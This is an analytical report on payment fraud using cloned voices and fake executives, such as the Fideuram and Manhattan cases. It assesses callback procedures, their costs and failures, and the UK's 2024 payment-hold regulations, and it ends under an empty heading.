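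The chairman also knew the lawyer personally and recognised the voice, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), which draws on an investigation by the newspaper Corriere della Sera. The best objection to the listening experiments is that people who know a speaker well would do better than strangers. In this case, knowing the speaker was not enough, even with €95 million at stake. One successful fraud can't show how often acquaintances are fooled, since newspapers would probably never have reported the call if the chairman had seen through it.

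The finance director made the transfers on the chairman's instruction, so at least two people handled the order. It is unclear whether the bank's rules required a further approval. If the director had called the chairman on a number already on file to ask whether the order was real, the chairman would have honestly said yes. Only a call to Intesa's chief executive could have exposed the fraud, and the chairman was better placed to make it than anyone below him. A useful check has to reach the person who supposedly started the request, because checking with someone who passed it on confirms only that they did so.

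Fideuram's internal controls raised the alarm only after money had left the bank. Il Giornale reports that a Chinese bank blocked and returned more than €40 million, and that prosecutors in Milan and Lisbon traced another €13 million to a Portuguese bank, where a judge froze it. La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* dates the fraud to 23–25 February. If the transfers were spread over those three days, a review at the end of the first day could have stopped the later ones.

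Published figures for the loss differ slightly. Reuters reports roughly €53 million recovered and some €36 million missing, which leaves about €6 million of the original €95 million unexplained. A later report, il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026), gives €59 million recovered, and La Stampa puts the loss at €39.5 million. Fideuram therefore seems to have recovered 56% to 62% of the money, leaving a final loss of €36 million to €42 million. Investigators believe the missing money is already in cryptocurrency.

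Prosecutors do not suspect the chairman of any offence. He resigned in March, citing personal reasons.

Milan prosecutors are also investigating two similar frauds on banks. In one, a manager allegedly authorised about €24 million of transactions in May after hearing a cloned voice. In the other, a smaller bank lost about €2 million. The investigators have not linked the three cases. If the accounts are right, people whose job is handling large transfers fell for much the same story in all three cases, at institutions with more formal controls than most companies.

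### The Manhattan indictment: a second impostor as the confirmation

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men over an alleged fraud that used the same combination of executive and lawyer on a much larger scale. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the case. "Super intelligence" is the department's term for what news reports call AI-generated voices and faces. Police arrested two of the men in Spain and one in Britain between June and September, and US requests for their extradition are pending. No court has convicted any of them on these charges, which lawyers for one of the men deny, according to Heaton's *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (2026).

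Prosecutors allege that the group took more than $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026. An impostor posing as the chief executive would contact an employee, often in accounting, about a confidential deal. The employee would then hear from an impostor posing as a lawyer working on the deal at a large international firm. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists alleged losses at six victims, ranging from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island-based bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. The others were two hospital systems, a mutual fund company and a pet food maker. The six losses add up to about $32 million, a quarter of the $129 million.

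The lawyer in this story serves as a second approver, but the fraudsters supply him. An employee who hears from the chief executive and then from outside counsel appears to have two independent confirmations. If one convincing call lowers the employee's suspicion of fraud from 1% to about 0.1%, as it reasonably could before cloning, a second, independent call would lower it to about 0.01%. But if the same group makes both calls, a convincing lawyer is just as likely to follow a fake chief executive as a real one, so the second call provides no further evidence that the request is genuine.

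Heaton, who runs an advisory business, argues that the fraud succeeded because companies let a convincing voice authorise a payment, rather than because the imitations were perfect. The alleged number of attempts partly supports this. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the number of companies targeted in the thousands. If the unnamed victims lost as much on average as the six named ones, about 24 companies paid, or roughly 1% or less of those targeted. The estimate is crude, because the indictment may name the victims with larger losses, and attempts that ended with an ignored email did not test payment controls. Still, it suggests that most companies did not pay, and that well-known cases give a misleading picture of how often ordinary checks fail.

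The alleged takings are more than four times the $30.3 million that the FBI labelled as AI-related business email compromise in 2025, although they span about 20 months and include victims outside the United States. If prosecutors prove the case, it will be strong evidence that the FBI's figure leaves out much of this fraud.

### Two attempts that failed

The indictment also describes a failed attempt. In October 2024, an employee of a large New York investment firm received a message that seemed to come from the chief executive, about a deal that required a nondisclosure agreement. The employee authorised a $2.85 million transfer, but the firm's operations department stopped it at the last moment, according to *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026).

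What alerted the department is not public, so we can't tell from this case which question or detail worked. The case does show that somebody could still stop the payment after an authorised employee had approved it. Operations staff were probably also better placed to doubt the payment, because they saw the order without the story that had persuaded their colleague. As far as the published account shows, they had not spoken to the supposed chief executive or lawyer, or promised to keep a secret.

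In a better-documented case, a question stopped an attempted fraud at Ferrari. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that a Ferrari executive had received messages, and then a call, from someone imitating the chief executive and asking for help with a confidential acquisition. The executive asked for the title of a book the real chief executive had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

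The question took a few seconds and did not require the listener to notice anything wrong with the voice. It tested something that a recording of the chief executive could not supply, although it was not out-of-band verification, because the answer would have come over the same call. A fraudster who had broken into the chief executive's mailbox might have known the answer, and the real chief executive might have forgotten it. An accounts clerk who has never spoken to the chief executive has no such question to ask, which is one reason fraudsters may prefer to approach clerks.

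### Why approvers fail together

The calculation depends on how often the second approver misses a fraud that the first one missed. Three features of these frauds make that more likely.

When a request appears to come from a senior executive, the second approver must also decide whether to question a superior. Fideuram's finance director had to consider both whether the transfers were legitimate and whether to challenge the chairman of the bank. An employee who wrongly challenges a real order faces immediate embarrassment or worse, while one who obeys a false order has the excuse that it seemed to come from a superior. A second approver with the same incentive as the first will tend to make the same mistake.

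Secrecy removes the people and papers that could contradict the story. A manager can check a clerk's work on an ordinary supplier payment against the purchase order, the delivery note and the supplier record. A confidential acquisition has none of these, and their absence looks normal. Secrecy also keeps the employee from mentioning the deal to a colleague who would know it doesn't exist. According to Brinsa, in *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money*, a script in the Manhattan case included a prepared answer for an employee who asked whether anyone else had signed the nondisclosure agreement. If that is right, the group expected the question and thought it dangerous.

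Urgency makes people rely on each other's approval. A manager with a day to consider a request can look for fresh evidence, but one with ten minutes has to rely mainly on the clerk's approval. The clerk may have entered the payment quickly, assuming the manager would check it properly.

Impostors were already posing as lawyers with urgent, confidential business before voice cloning became cheap. Il Giornale places the Fideuram case in a series of frauds on large Italian companies, including one that took €18 million from the engineering group Maire Tecnimont. Cloning helps impostors convince employees who are doubtful enough to want to hear a voice or see a face, which weakens the check that a second approver with little time is most likely to make.

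Companies can reduce the joint error by improving either person's accuracy. In the correlated example, halving either the clerk's 30% or the manager's 80% cuts the joint rate from 24% to 12%. Halving the clerk's figure by training people to hear clones is likely to be hard, because most listeners are close to guessing. Halving the manager's figure may be easier, because it mainly requires giving the manager information that did not come through the clerk. The manager could confirm the request with the person who supposedly made it, using contact details already on file, or at least ask someone who would know about the deal.

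An approver is a poor check on an order if they report to the person giving it or have already taken part in the persuasive call. The New York firm benefited because people outside the conversation had the power to stop a payment. Other companies can set this up by letting operations staff hold a large transfer without first convincing the executive who ordered it that something is wrong.

A company can also decide in advance that no confidentiality agreement allows a payment to be kept secret from its approvers, and name the two or three people who will know about any genuine acquisition. This somewhat hinders real deals, which sometimes need secrecy and speed, but most companies make few acquisitions, and a real chief executive can confirm one in a minute. The rule works best if it applies to every large payment, even those nobody doubts, because then a finance director can question the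 chairman as a matter of routine, without accusing him of anything.

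## Callbacks: procedure, cost and failures

A manager can call the supplier back to get evidence that did not come through the clerk. The conversation may take two minutes, but finding a trustworthy number and reaching the right person usually take longer. Several organizations have lost money because staff used the wrong number or never made the call.

### What triggers the call

Calling about every invoice would take too long, so companies make callbacks only for a new payee, a change to an existing payee's bank details, or a payment above a set amount. The manufacturer would call before sending its first $80,000 to a new account, but not before each later payment to it.

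A callback rule that covers only changed account numbers is too narrow. In January 2020 a fraudster posing as a contractor on a police building wrote to the city of Fresno, California, and asked for electronic payments instead of paper checks. The city had no earlier account number to compare with the new one. Fresno County Civil Grand Jury's *Gone Phishing* (2024) notes that suppliers rarely ask for this switch, which is a good reason for it to trigger a callback. The rule in UW System (2019), from the administration of Wisconsin's public universities, also covers changes to a supplier's phone number, email or postal address. A thief may make one of those changes first to prepare for the callback.

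The event itself should trigger a callback, whether or not an employee is suspicious. If staff call only when something looks wrong, they won't check the most convincing frauds. Finance staff used to look for spelling mistakes, but a fraudster can now have a chatbot remove them, as a Truist executive points out in AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes, Payments Fraud Is Only Getting More Sophisticated* (2026).

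The old bank details should stay in the supplier record until someone has completed the callback. One respondent to AFP's survey described a case in which a fraudster took over a supplier's mailbox, sent fake invoices and asked for a change of bank account. Staff entered the new account before the treasury department could confirm it, and the invoices passed every normal approval. Stampli, which sells accounts-payable software, recommends in *A vendor emailed new bank details* getting a second person's approval after the call and before any payment uses the new account.

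### Where the number comes from

The Wyoming State Auditor's Office's *Banking Verification Form* (2026) requires state employees to record the phone number they called and how they obtained it. They may not take the number from the person who requested the change. This is stricter than telling staff to use a trusted number, because an employee who copied the number from the email requesting the change would have to admit it in writing or lie.

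The phone number usually comes from the supplier record, but an old contract or invoice may also do. UW System defines a "past invoice" as one that it received and successfully processed before the current request. This excludes an invoice that arrives with the new bank details, since a fraudster could have put his own phone number on it. It would not exclude the fake invoices in the AFP case, because the company had processed those too. An invoice from a year ago for goods that staff remember receiving is safer.

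New suppliers are harder to verify by callback because the company has no number on file. The Fresno grand jury recommended that the city use only the details in approved contract documents. If there is no contract, an employee can look up the supplier's switchboard number in an official company register, or ask a colleague who has visited the supplier. A number from a web search is weaker evidence because a fraudster can build a website.

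### Who calls and what they ask

Trustpair, which sells account verification, recommends in *What Are Call Back Procedures?* that the caller be someone other than the person who initiated or approved the request. The employee who handled the emails may already believe the request is genuine. The caller needs to speak to someone with authority over the supplier's bank details, because a receptionist's assurance confirms very little. Wyoming's employees therefore record the name and job title of the person they speak to.

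Organizations disagree about how callers should ask suppliers to confirm bank details. UNC's *Safely Updating Vendor Bank Accounts* (2020) has a script in which university staff name the bank, read out the last four digits of the account and ask whether these are correct. Trustpair advises against this because it encourages the supplier to say yes, and tells callers to have the supplier state the details instead.

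The open question is better, but mainly because it stops an honest supplier in a hurry from agreeing to whatever the caller reads out. It doesn't help if the fraudster answers the phone, because he chose the new account and can recite its number. To catch him, the caller needs to ask about something that isn't in the request, such as the previous account number. Even this can fail if the fraudster has been reading the supplier's email for weeks.

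They also disagree about video. The University of Rochester (2024) requires a phone call and rules out Zoom, Skype and Teams, partly because a fraudster can change the on-screen name. The Massachusetts Comptroller's *What should I Verify?* tells state agencies to verify bank changes directly with the requester by Zoom, Teams or FaceTime. Rochester has the better argument. After the Arup fraud, a face on a screen is weak evidence, while a call to the phone number in the supplier record at least goes to a line the supplier gave the company earlier. A video meeting would be just as good if the payer sent the invitation to an address already on file, but the phrase "directly with the requester" leaves that unclear.

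In AFP's article, a former treasurer describes a company that received a deepfaked payment request through the messaging service Slack. The company then began requiring new suppliers to confirm their bank details on a recorded video call, and kept the recording in case of a later dispute. The recording helps establish who said what, which an ordinary phone call does not, but it doesn't prove that the person on screen was really from the supplier.

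After the call, the employee records the date, the number called, its source and the person who answered, and someone else should review the entry before releasing any money. This review can easily become a formality. Deloitte gives an example in an apparently fictional teaching case about a clothing company that processed about 110 changes of bank details in eleven months. Only five of the forms contained the information company policy required. The manager who reviewed them had mainly checked that each form included a bank account number, which a fraudulent form would also include.

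### When nobody answers

If the supplier doesn't pick up, the employee tries again later, asks for another known contact, and leaves the old bank details in place. A voicemail is reasonable if it leaves out the account number. When somebody rings back, the employee should hang up and dial the number on file again, because an incoming call doesn't prove the caller's identity. This precaution adds a third call attempt.

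Some suppliers answer the callback but won't confirm bank details over the phone because their own anti-fraud rules forbid it, according to Richardson, who trains the staff who maintain supplier records. Such rules make sense for suppliers. AFP's respondents reported calls from impostors posing as banks, customers and suppliers, some of them trying to validate bank details. The steel supplier cannot tell at once whether the caller really works for the manufacturer, but it can check by ringing the manufacturer on a number from its own files, in which case one change of bank details requires two callbacks.

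Consumers are probably harder to reach than companies with an accounts department. TransUnion's *Insurance brands overcoming fraud fears* describes a survey in which many consumers had ignored genuine calls because they thought the calls were fraudulent. TransUnion has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells a service that displays a company's name on outgoing calls, but the finding is plausible, since some people have stopped answering unknown numbers.

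Someone has to decide what to do when a callback doesn't confirm a change of bank details. Massachusetts tells staff to consult a supervisor. Wyoming lets staff verify the change face to face, preferably with a government photo ID, which is more practical for a local builder than for an overseas steelmaker. Paying the old account may be safe if it is still open, but a supplier that has changed banks could wait weeks for its money.

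### When a bank calls its customer

Banks also make callbacks, but they check whether the customer ordered the payment. The manufacturer's bank calls the manufacturer, not the steel supplier, so the call doesn't establish whether the supplier changed its account. If a deceived clerk entered the payment, the manufacturer will truthfully confirm that it ordered the payment, and the money will go to the thief.

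The bank's call is useful when a criminal sends an instruction in the customer's name. About one in five funds-transfer frauds among the 2025 claims of Coalition, a cyber insurer, came from instructions sent straight to the bank, with an average loss of $218,000 (Hurley, 2026). The insured company's employees took no part in these transactions, so calling suppliers could not have prevented them. In the other cases, presumably, an employee was deceived into paying or helping, and would often have confirmed the payment in good faith if the bank had called.

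Impostors also get past bank callbacks. Some of Coalition's clients contacted their bank about missing money and learned that the bank had received authorization by email or phone. In some cases the impostor had also passed a second test by giving information that criminals can buy or steal, such as a mother's maiden name or an account number.

Coalition has also seen more criminals pose as bank employees, and it advises anyone who receives a call from their bank to hang up and ring the bank themselves. A bank that phones customers about large payments therefore has to persuade them to take its calls seriously while teaching them not to trust such calls.

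### What the effectiveness ratings measure

AFP asked respondents which controls they use against business email compromise and how effective they consider them. The table lists the five most common controls. The effectiveness ratings for each control add up to about 100%, so they appear to come only from organizations that use it.

| Control | Organizations using it | Rated very effective | Rated effective |
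|---|---|---|---|
| Policies to verify changes to invoices, bank and contact details | 96% | 58% | 33% |
| Training staff to recognise fraudulent emails | 96% | 42% | 42% |
| Calling an authorised contact at the payee on a number from official records | 94% | 63% | 31% |
| Senior management sign-off above a threshold | 94% | 52% | 32% |
| Rules against starting payments on the basis of emails | 91% | 53% | 35% |

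Callbacks were the highest-rated control in the survey, and the remaining 6% of users called them somewhat effective. The Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Risk Officer Report* (2026), a survey of 403 financial institutions, also lists mandatory callbacks and PIN codes among respondents' suggested remedies for wire fraud.

These are experienced people's opinions and deserve some weight, but neither survey measured how much fraud callbacks prevent. A treasurer whose clerk exposed a fraud by phone will naturally rate the control highly, but so may one who lost money because a clerk skipped the call and who blames the clerk. The ratings could therefore reflect how companies intend callbacks to work, not how staff carry them out. Treasurers may also not know whether they have faced a deepfake. According to AFP's article, 6% of respondents had a confirmed deepfake incident and 40% were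 unsure.

There seems to be no published comparison of losses before and after a company introduced callbacks, or between similar companies with and without them. AFP's survey is poorly suited to such a comparison because 94% of its 465 respondents use callbacks. That leaves only about 28 organizations without them, and those probably differ in other ways. The survey's loss figures also cover every kind of payment fraud, including forged checks, which a call to a supplier cannot stop.

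A company could get better evidence from its own records by counting the fraudulent change requests it received, the number that callbacks exposed and the number that got through. These counts would still miss fraudsters who gave up after learning that the company calls its suppliers. Without such counts, the case for callbacks rests on the expectation that a real supplier that never asked for a change will usually say so if the right employee answers.

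### How callbacks fail

The simplest way for a callback to fail is for staff to call the number in the fraudulent message. AFP's survey includes a company where someone posing as a client emailed new bank details, and accounts staff confirmed them by calling the number in the email. The company avoided a loss by luck. Its system did not save the new details correctly, so the payment went to the real client. When the fraudster complained, the company sent a wire, which was returned because his account could not receive wires. Staff spoke to the real client only after that.

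A more careful employee takes the number from the supplier record, but a criminal may have altered it beforehand. The same trick works against banks. Elliott's *Account Takeover* describes a bank that becomes suspicious of a large wire, calls the preferred number in the customer's profile, and reaches the criminal. If old numbers stay on file with the date of each change, the caller can check whether the phone number changed shortly before the bank details did and, if so, try the previous one.

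Criminals can also forward a line's calls to themselves, so that they answer even when the caller dials the correct number on record. As early as 2007, phishers were telling bank customers to "verify" their phone number by dialling a code that forwarded their calls, so that the phisher could answer when the bank rang about a suspicious transfer. Verizon's *Keeping scammers out of bank communications* describes a more recent victim whom thieves persuaded to enter codes that started wire transfers and forwarded the bank's calls to the thieves. To divert calls this way, the criminal must deceive the owner of the line as well as the payer. This should be harder with a supplier's switchboard than with one person's mobile, although an accounts manager who works from home may have only a mobile.

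A cloned voice helps a fraudster less in a callback than in an incoming call. If the clerk dials a genuine number and the supplier's real account manager answers, the fraudster is not on the call. A clone is useful once the fraudster has altered the number or diverted the call, because a clerk who knows the account manager might notice a stranger's voice. According to Traceless' *Vendor Payment Fraud and Why Verification Keeps Failing*, the anti-impersonation firm Doppel considers voice cloning less common than another route to success in supplier fraud. This is a vendor's observation rather than a count, but it is consistent with how callbacks work.

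In the two best-documented failures, both in city governments, the fraudsters needed no such skill because staff did not follow the procedure. Fresno lost $613,737 in two payments, on 30 January and 5 March 2020. The city's largely unwritten procedures required staff to telephone a supplier that asked to change its payment method, but staff did not authenticate the form requesting the change. They also missed or ignored other warnings. A test message to the new account failed, one of the city's emails bounced, and the fraudster supplied several accounts in different states and used an email address ending in ".us" instead of the contractor's ".com". An end-of-day review of large payments could have stopped the transfers, but nobody carried it out.

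Fresno now requires staff to call the number already on file, not the one on the change form. The grand jury approved of the rule but warned that it could fail for the same reason as the earlier safeguards, since it works only if staff follow it. A survey of controls would have missed this problem, because even before the fraud Fresno had a policy of verifying changes.

Better training may not be enough. Hamilton, Ontario, lost about $274,000 after staff changed a supplier's bank details twice in response to emails, in late 2023 and around the new year. According to The Public Record's *274000 stolen from the City of Hamilton in business email compromise fraud* (2025), the city's auditor found that employees overlooked red flags and did not follow procedures that fraud training had emphasised a few months earlier. The city learned of the fraud when the real supplier asked about overdue payments.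 A verification call immediately takes time from an employee with a queue of invoices and an impatient "supplier", and the employee very rarely sees any benefit from it.

The relative importance of these failures follows from a simple formula:

Share of frauds caught = share on which staff make the call properly × share of those calls that expose the fraud

As an invented example, suppose staff call properly on 80% of fraudulent requests and a proper call exposes 95% of frauds, so the company catches 76%. If proper calls exposed every fraud, it would still catch only 80%, but if staff called properly on 95% of fraudulent requests, it would catch about 90%. Fresno and Hamilton suggest that skipped or improper calls are the bigger problem. Companies may also overestimate how often staff call properly on fraudulent requests, because fraudsters create urgency, which could lead staff to skip the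 call more often than on ordinary requests. Software that blocks a new account from being saved until a second employee has reviewed the call record would probably help more than another reminder to be careful.

### What one callback costs

Official statistics give good figures for wages but not for how long callbacks take. The median American bookkeeping or accounting clerk earned $24.36 an hour in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*. Benefits make up 30% of what private employers spend on labour, according to the Bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026), so such a clerk costs an employer about $35 an hour. That is close to the $36.42 average for private office and administrative staff in the Bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). Managers and business and finance specialists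 cost $87.69. A city like Fresno would pay more for its clerks, since office staff in state and local government cost $46.76 an hour.

No comparable source reports how long a callback takes. Eftsure's *Call back procedures* describes callbacks as time-consuming and a drain on accounts staff, but Eftsure has a reason to exaggerate because it sells software for verifying payees. Rochester has less reason to, and its guidance includes a question from staff about why changing bank details is "so much more work now".

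The closest official figures are for the form on which federal suppliers give their bank details. The U.S. Treasury's *Supporting Statement* for that form allows 15 minutes of the supplier's time and 3 minutes for the agency to process it, which comes to about $13 a form at the Treasury's wage rates. This is also an estimate, and it covers paperwork rather than a phone call, but it shows what officials think is reasonable for handling the same information.

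The minutes in the table are therefore assumptions. The number of failed attempts depends on how often the supplier answers. If each call has the same chance of success, a 50% answer rate means two attempts on average, including one failure, and a 20% rate means five, including four failures. The central case uses the 50% rate and the high case uses the 20% rate. The payer's clerk and the supplier's staff cost $36.42 an hour, and the reviewer costs $87.69.

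| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the number, preparing and recording the call | 3 min | 6 min | 12 min |
| Failed attempts | None | 1, taking 3 min | 4, taking 16 min |
| Conversation | 2 min | 4 min | 7 min |
| Payer's clerk in total | 5 min | 13 min | 35 min |
| Second employee's review | None | 2 min | 10 min |
| Supplier's staff | 2 min | 8 min | 15 min |
| Labour cost to the payer | $3 | $11 | $36 |
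| Labour cost to the supplier | $1 | $5 | $9 |
| **Total labour cost per completed callback** | **$4** | **$16** | **$45** |
| Waiting | Same day | 1 business day | 5 business days |

The low case assumes that a known contact answers at once and the company skips the review. Skipping it saves money but gives up a useful safeguard. In the central case, the supplier's eight minutes include finding the account details and dealing with the missed call. The high case uses the Treasury's 15 minutes for the supplier. Costs could be higher if the supplier insists on making its own callback or refuses to confirm anything by phone.

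Nearly all the uncertainty in the cost estimate comes from how long callbacks take. Different wage assumptions might move the central figure by a few dollars, while the time assumptions produce a tenfold range. A company would learn more about its costs by timing fifty of its own callbacks than from any national statistic.

A bank's call to its customer should cost a similar amount. Tellers earn a median of $43,030 a year, or about $30 an hour with benefits, so 13 minutes of a teller's time would cost the bank roughly $6. Staff who handle large wires may well earn more. The customer's time is often expensive too, since the person authorised to confirm a large payment may be a finance director.

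Published waiting times cover the whole process of updating a supplier record, not just the call. Southern Methodist University's *Accounts Payable Procedures* allows up to two extra business days. The American utility AEP tells suppliers in *Banking Changes* that the process can take up to five business days from submission, including contacting the supplier to confirm the change. The central case assumes that the clerk reaches the supplier on the business day after a failed first attempt, and the high case uses AEP's five-day limit. Since both organizations publish maximums, typical waits are probably shorter.

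Often the wait costs nothing. If the steel supplier reports its new account three weeks before the invoice is due, the manufacturer can spend several days on the callback and still pay on time. If the request arrives on the due date, the supplier has to finance the delay:

Cost of waiting = payment × annual interest rate × days ÷ 365

At 8% a year, each day of delay on an $80,000 payment costs the supplier about $18, slightly more than the central labour cost. The high case of five business days normally includes a weekend, so it comes to about $123. The combined loss to the two companies is smaller because the manufacturer keeps the use of the money in the meantime. For large payments that are already due, a company could therefore reduce the total cost more by calling promptly than by shortening the call.

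## Payment holds: slowing transfers that had become instant

A callback has to happen before the money leaves the account, but an instant payment allows little time for one. A payment hold creates that time by delaying a payment while the bank investigates suspected fraud, though customers lose some of the speed they gained when transfers became faster. Faster Payments, Britain's near-instant transfer system, routinely delivers money in under a second, according to a paper UK Finance wrote for the Treasury around 2022.

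### From alert to decision

Banks use software to score outgoing payments for signs of fraud. One sign rarely proves much, but several together raise the score. UK Finance gives the example of a customer who sends nearly all their savings to a firm that doesn't take part in payee-name checks and appears in a growing number of fraud reports. When the score is high enough, the software raises an alert, and the bank holds the payment until its fraud team has reviewed it.

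Staff resolve many alerts the same day. If they still have doubts, they contact the customer by phone, text or in-app message, then release or refuse the payment. If the customer doesn't respond, the bank generally keeps the payment on hold and reverses it at a set time.

A bank can take much longer to convince a customer that they are being defrauded than to reach them. One bank in UK Finance's paper refused to send £475,000 for an 82-year-old woman who wanted to buy a house for a friend. She kept suggesting other ways to send the money and tried a second bank, until the police and her family persuaded her that the friend was a fraudster. Another customer, aged 76, lost £262,000 to a fake bitcoin investment. Her bank had blocked her account several times and police had come to the branch, but the bank did not believe the law let it delay her payments further. UK Finance chose these cases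 to argue for a change in the law, and both involved individuals rather than companies.

At the time, a British bank had to deliver most payments by the end of the next business day or refuse them. Some banks held suspicious payments for longer, at their own legal risk. At one of these, 5% of confirmed scams took longer than the limit to resolve. A bank that kept to the limit resolved 62% of its alerts in time and reversed the other 38%. Customers resubmitted about a fifth of the reversed payments, and the bank never learned what happened to the rest. Some of those customers may have decided not to pay, and some may have paid the same fraudster through another bank.

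The 5% figure covers only confirmed scams, whereas the 38% figure covers every alert, including those on genuine payments whose senders had not answered the bank's messages.

### What the 2024 regulations allow

HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), in force since 30 October 2024, lets banks hold a suspicious payment for longer, until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the order. To do this, a bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and must establish those grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order. It may use the extra time only to contact the payer or another relevant party and decide whether to send the money.

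The government describes this as an extra 72 hours, although a weekend can make it longer. If a manufacturer orders a payment on Thursday morning, the ordinary deadline is the end of Friday, but a hold can extend it to the end of the following Wednesday.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, explains what evidence a bank needs to hold a payment in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). The bank's suspicion must rest on objective facts rather than speculation, but the bank doesn't need to know that the payment is fraudulent. An unusual payment, such as a manufacturer's first payment to a new steel supplier, justifies further enquiry but isn't necessarily suspicious. A report that the receiving account had previously taken stolen money would be much stronger evidence.

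The FCA's draft included a list of fraud types and risk factors. Most firms that commented on the list wanted changes, partly because fraud evolves and partly because banks might feel obliged to hold any payment that matched an item. Others wanted to keep it, hoping it would protect legitimate payments. The FCA removed the list, which leaves more to each bank's judgement and probably makes holds harder for customers to predict.

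A bank must release a held payment as soon as its enquiries show that it should, without waiting for the deadline. Until then the money should stay in the payer's account, where it can earn interest but the payer can't spend it. By the end of the business day after it receives the order, the bank must also tell the payer about the hold, the reasons for it and anything the payer needs to do, unless that would be unlawful.

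The consumer group Which? supported the power, but in *HMT consultation on delaying payments where fraud is suspected* it asked for this notice to include specific reasons and an easy way to contact the bank. The regulator partly meets both requests in its guidance. It asks banks to explain the grounds for their suspicion and notes that they will probably need staff whom customers can reach in real time.

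If a hold causes the payer to incur charges or interest, the bank must cover them, whether or not it eventually sends the payment. For example, a customer whose credit card payment arrives late can recover the late fee. The FCA interprets this duty as excluding wider losses, such as lost profit from a missed investment. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer probably could not recover the cost of a production line that stopped because an unpaid supplier withheld steel.

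The extra time applies only to sterling payments within the United Kingdom that the payer initiates. It would not cover a payment that a British company sent to Hong Kong on the orders of a cloned executive. The regulations also give the receiving bank no new power. The government saw no need to legislate on incoming payments, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2024). In the regulator's view, a receiving bank can already withhold money without liability if releasing it would break money-laundering or terrorist-financing law.

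### How much a hold helps a company

A bank that queries a company's payment may reach the deceived clerk who entered it, as can happen with an ordinary bank callback. The hold is more useful if notice of it prompts a colleague of the clerk to ring the supplier on the number in the supplier record, or if the bank asks the receiving bank about the account. The FCA encourages banks to exchange information about held payments but doesn't require it. Some respondents to its consultation said there was no legal framework or shared system for exchanging information when a customer submits a payment.

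A payment hold would usually expire before the fraud came to light. At one large British bank in 2021, victims took an average of 7.7 days to report impersonation scams in which the fraudster posed as someone other than the police or bank staff. That is well beyond the maximum hold, though a few very late reports may have raised the average.

Any business larger than a micro-enterprise can also agree with its bank that the hold rules won't apply to its payments. A micro-enterprise has fewer than ten employees and annual turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €2 million. Micro-enterprises can't opt out because they probably lack the bargaining power to agree terms with a bank, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). Consumers and charities can't opt out either.

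A company that pays wages on a fixed day might want to opt out. Opting out removes only the extra time, and the bank can still screen the company's payments and refuse suspicious ones. Without that time, the bank could refuse on the first day a genuine payment that it might have released on the third.

### The government's cost-benefit case

The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) is an independent body that reviews the government's estimates of what new rules will cost business. Its opinion, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), records that the Treasury's first impact assessment was not fit for purpose. The assessment did not put a monetary value on most of the costs of using holds and did not address the effect on businesses that make payments.

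It also contained a spreadsheet error. The first version put the number of payments raising a potential fraud alert at 16 million to 27 million a year. The corrected range was 2.7 million to 16.4 million, or 0.04% to 0.24% of all payments. The Treasury's best estimate was 0.12%, or about 8 million. The underlying range came from UK Finance, whose members wanted the power, though probably no other body had the data.

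The revised assessment put the net benefit at £87.7 million. Banks and other payment firms would gain £86.3 million of this because they would reimburse fewer victims of fraud. Consumers would gain the other £1.4 million by avoiding the excess of up to £100 that a firm can deduct from a reimbursement.

When the regulations reached Parliament two months later, HM Treasury's best estimate of the benefit was £115.5 million over ten years, within a range of £38.5 million to £231 million. It did not explain the increase. Payment firms' share rose by only about £10 million, so most of the additional benefit was for their customers.

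The £87.7 million includes a very small cost to banks for learning the rules, but not what they would spend on new systems and on contacting customers, or the cost to customers whose legitimate payments arrive late. These omissions matter because the benefit per alert is small. The best estimate of the annual benefit to business was £9.3 million at 2019 prices, or a little over £1 an alert. The ratio is about the same at both ends of the range because the estimated benefit rises in step with the number of alerts. In effect, the calculation assumes that additional alerts would prevent as much fraud as the earlier ones.

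Most of those alerts would have happened without the new power, and many end within a day. The benefit should therefore be compared with the cost of the holds that last longer, but nobody knew how many there would be. The table uses three possible shares of the 8 million alerts. UK Finance assumed 10% for illustration, and the other two come from the banks described earlier.

| Share of alerts held beyond the next business day | Longer holds a year | Estimated benefit per longer hold |
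|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 million | £23 |
| 10% | 0.8 million | £11 |
| 38% | 3.1 million | £3 |

At the 10% rate, two 13-minute phone calls by bank staff could use up most of the £11, before counting any cost to the customer. If 38% of alerts led to longer holds, one call might cost more than the benefit. But the estimate leaves out the distress that victims avoid when a bank stops a scam, which is a large benefit for someone about to lose their savings. The official figures therefore don't show whether the power produces a net gain.

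The RPC accepted the omission partly because the Treasury had obtained a little cost information from the industry and explained in detail why that information could not support reliable estimates. The RPC thought asking again would probably be unproductive. It also reasoned that the cost to banks must be lower than the benefit, because they would not otherwise use an optional power. For customers, the conditions on holds meant that the share of payments affected should be very small, and small and medium-sized businesses could opt out.

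The argument from choice works for a bank's own costs but not for its customers'. Suppose a hold costs the bank £5 in staff time, saves it £8 in expected reimbursement, and costs the customer £10 in disruption. The bank gains £3, so it has good reason to use the hold, but the bank and the customer together lose £7. The bank does bear some of the customer's cost, because it must cover charges and interest and risks losing an annoyed customer. It does not bear all of it, because much of the disruption never appears as a charge and few customers change banks over one late payment.

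Even after the revisions, the RPC rated the plan for monitoring the policy as weak. It asked the Treasury to specify what data the regulator would collect and how it would use them to judge the benefits and risks.

### How many held payments are genuine

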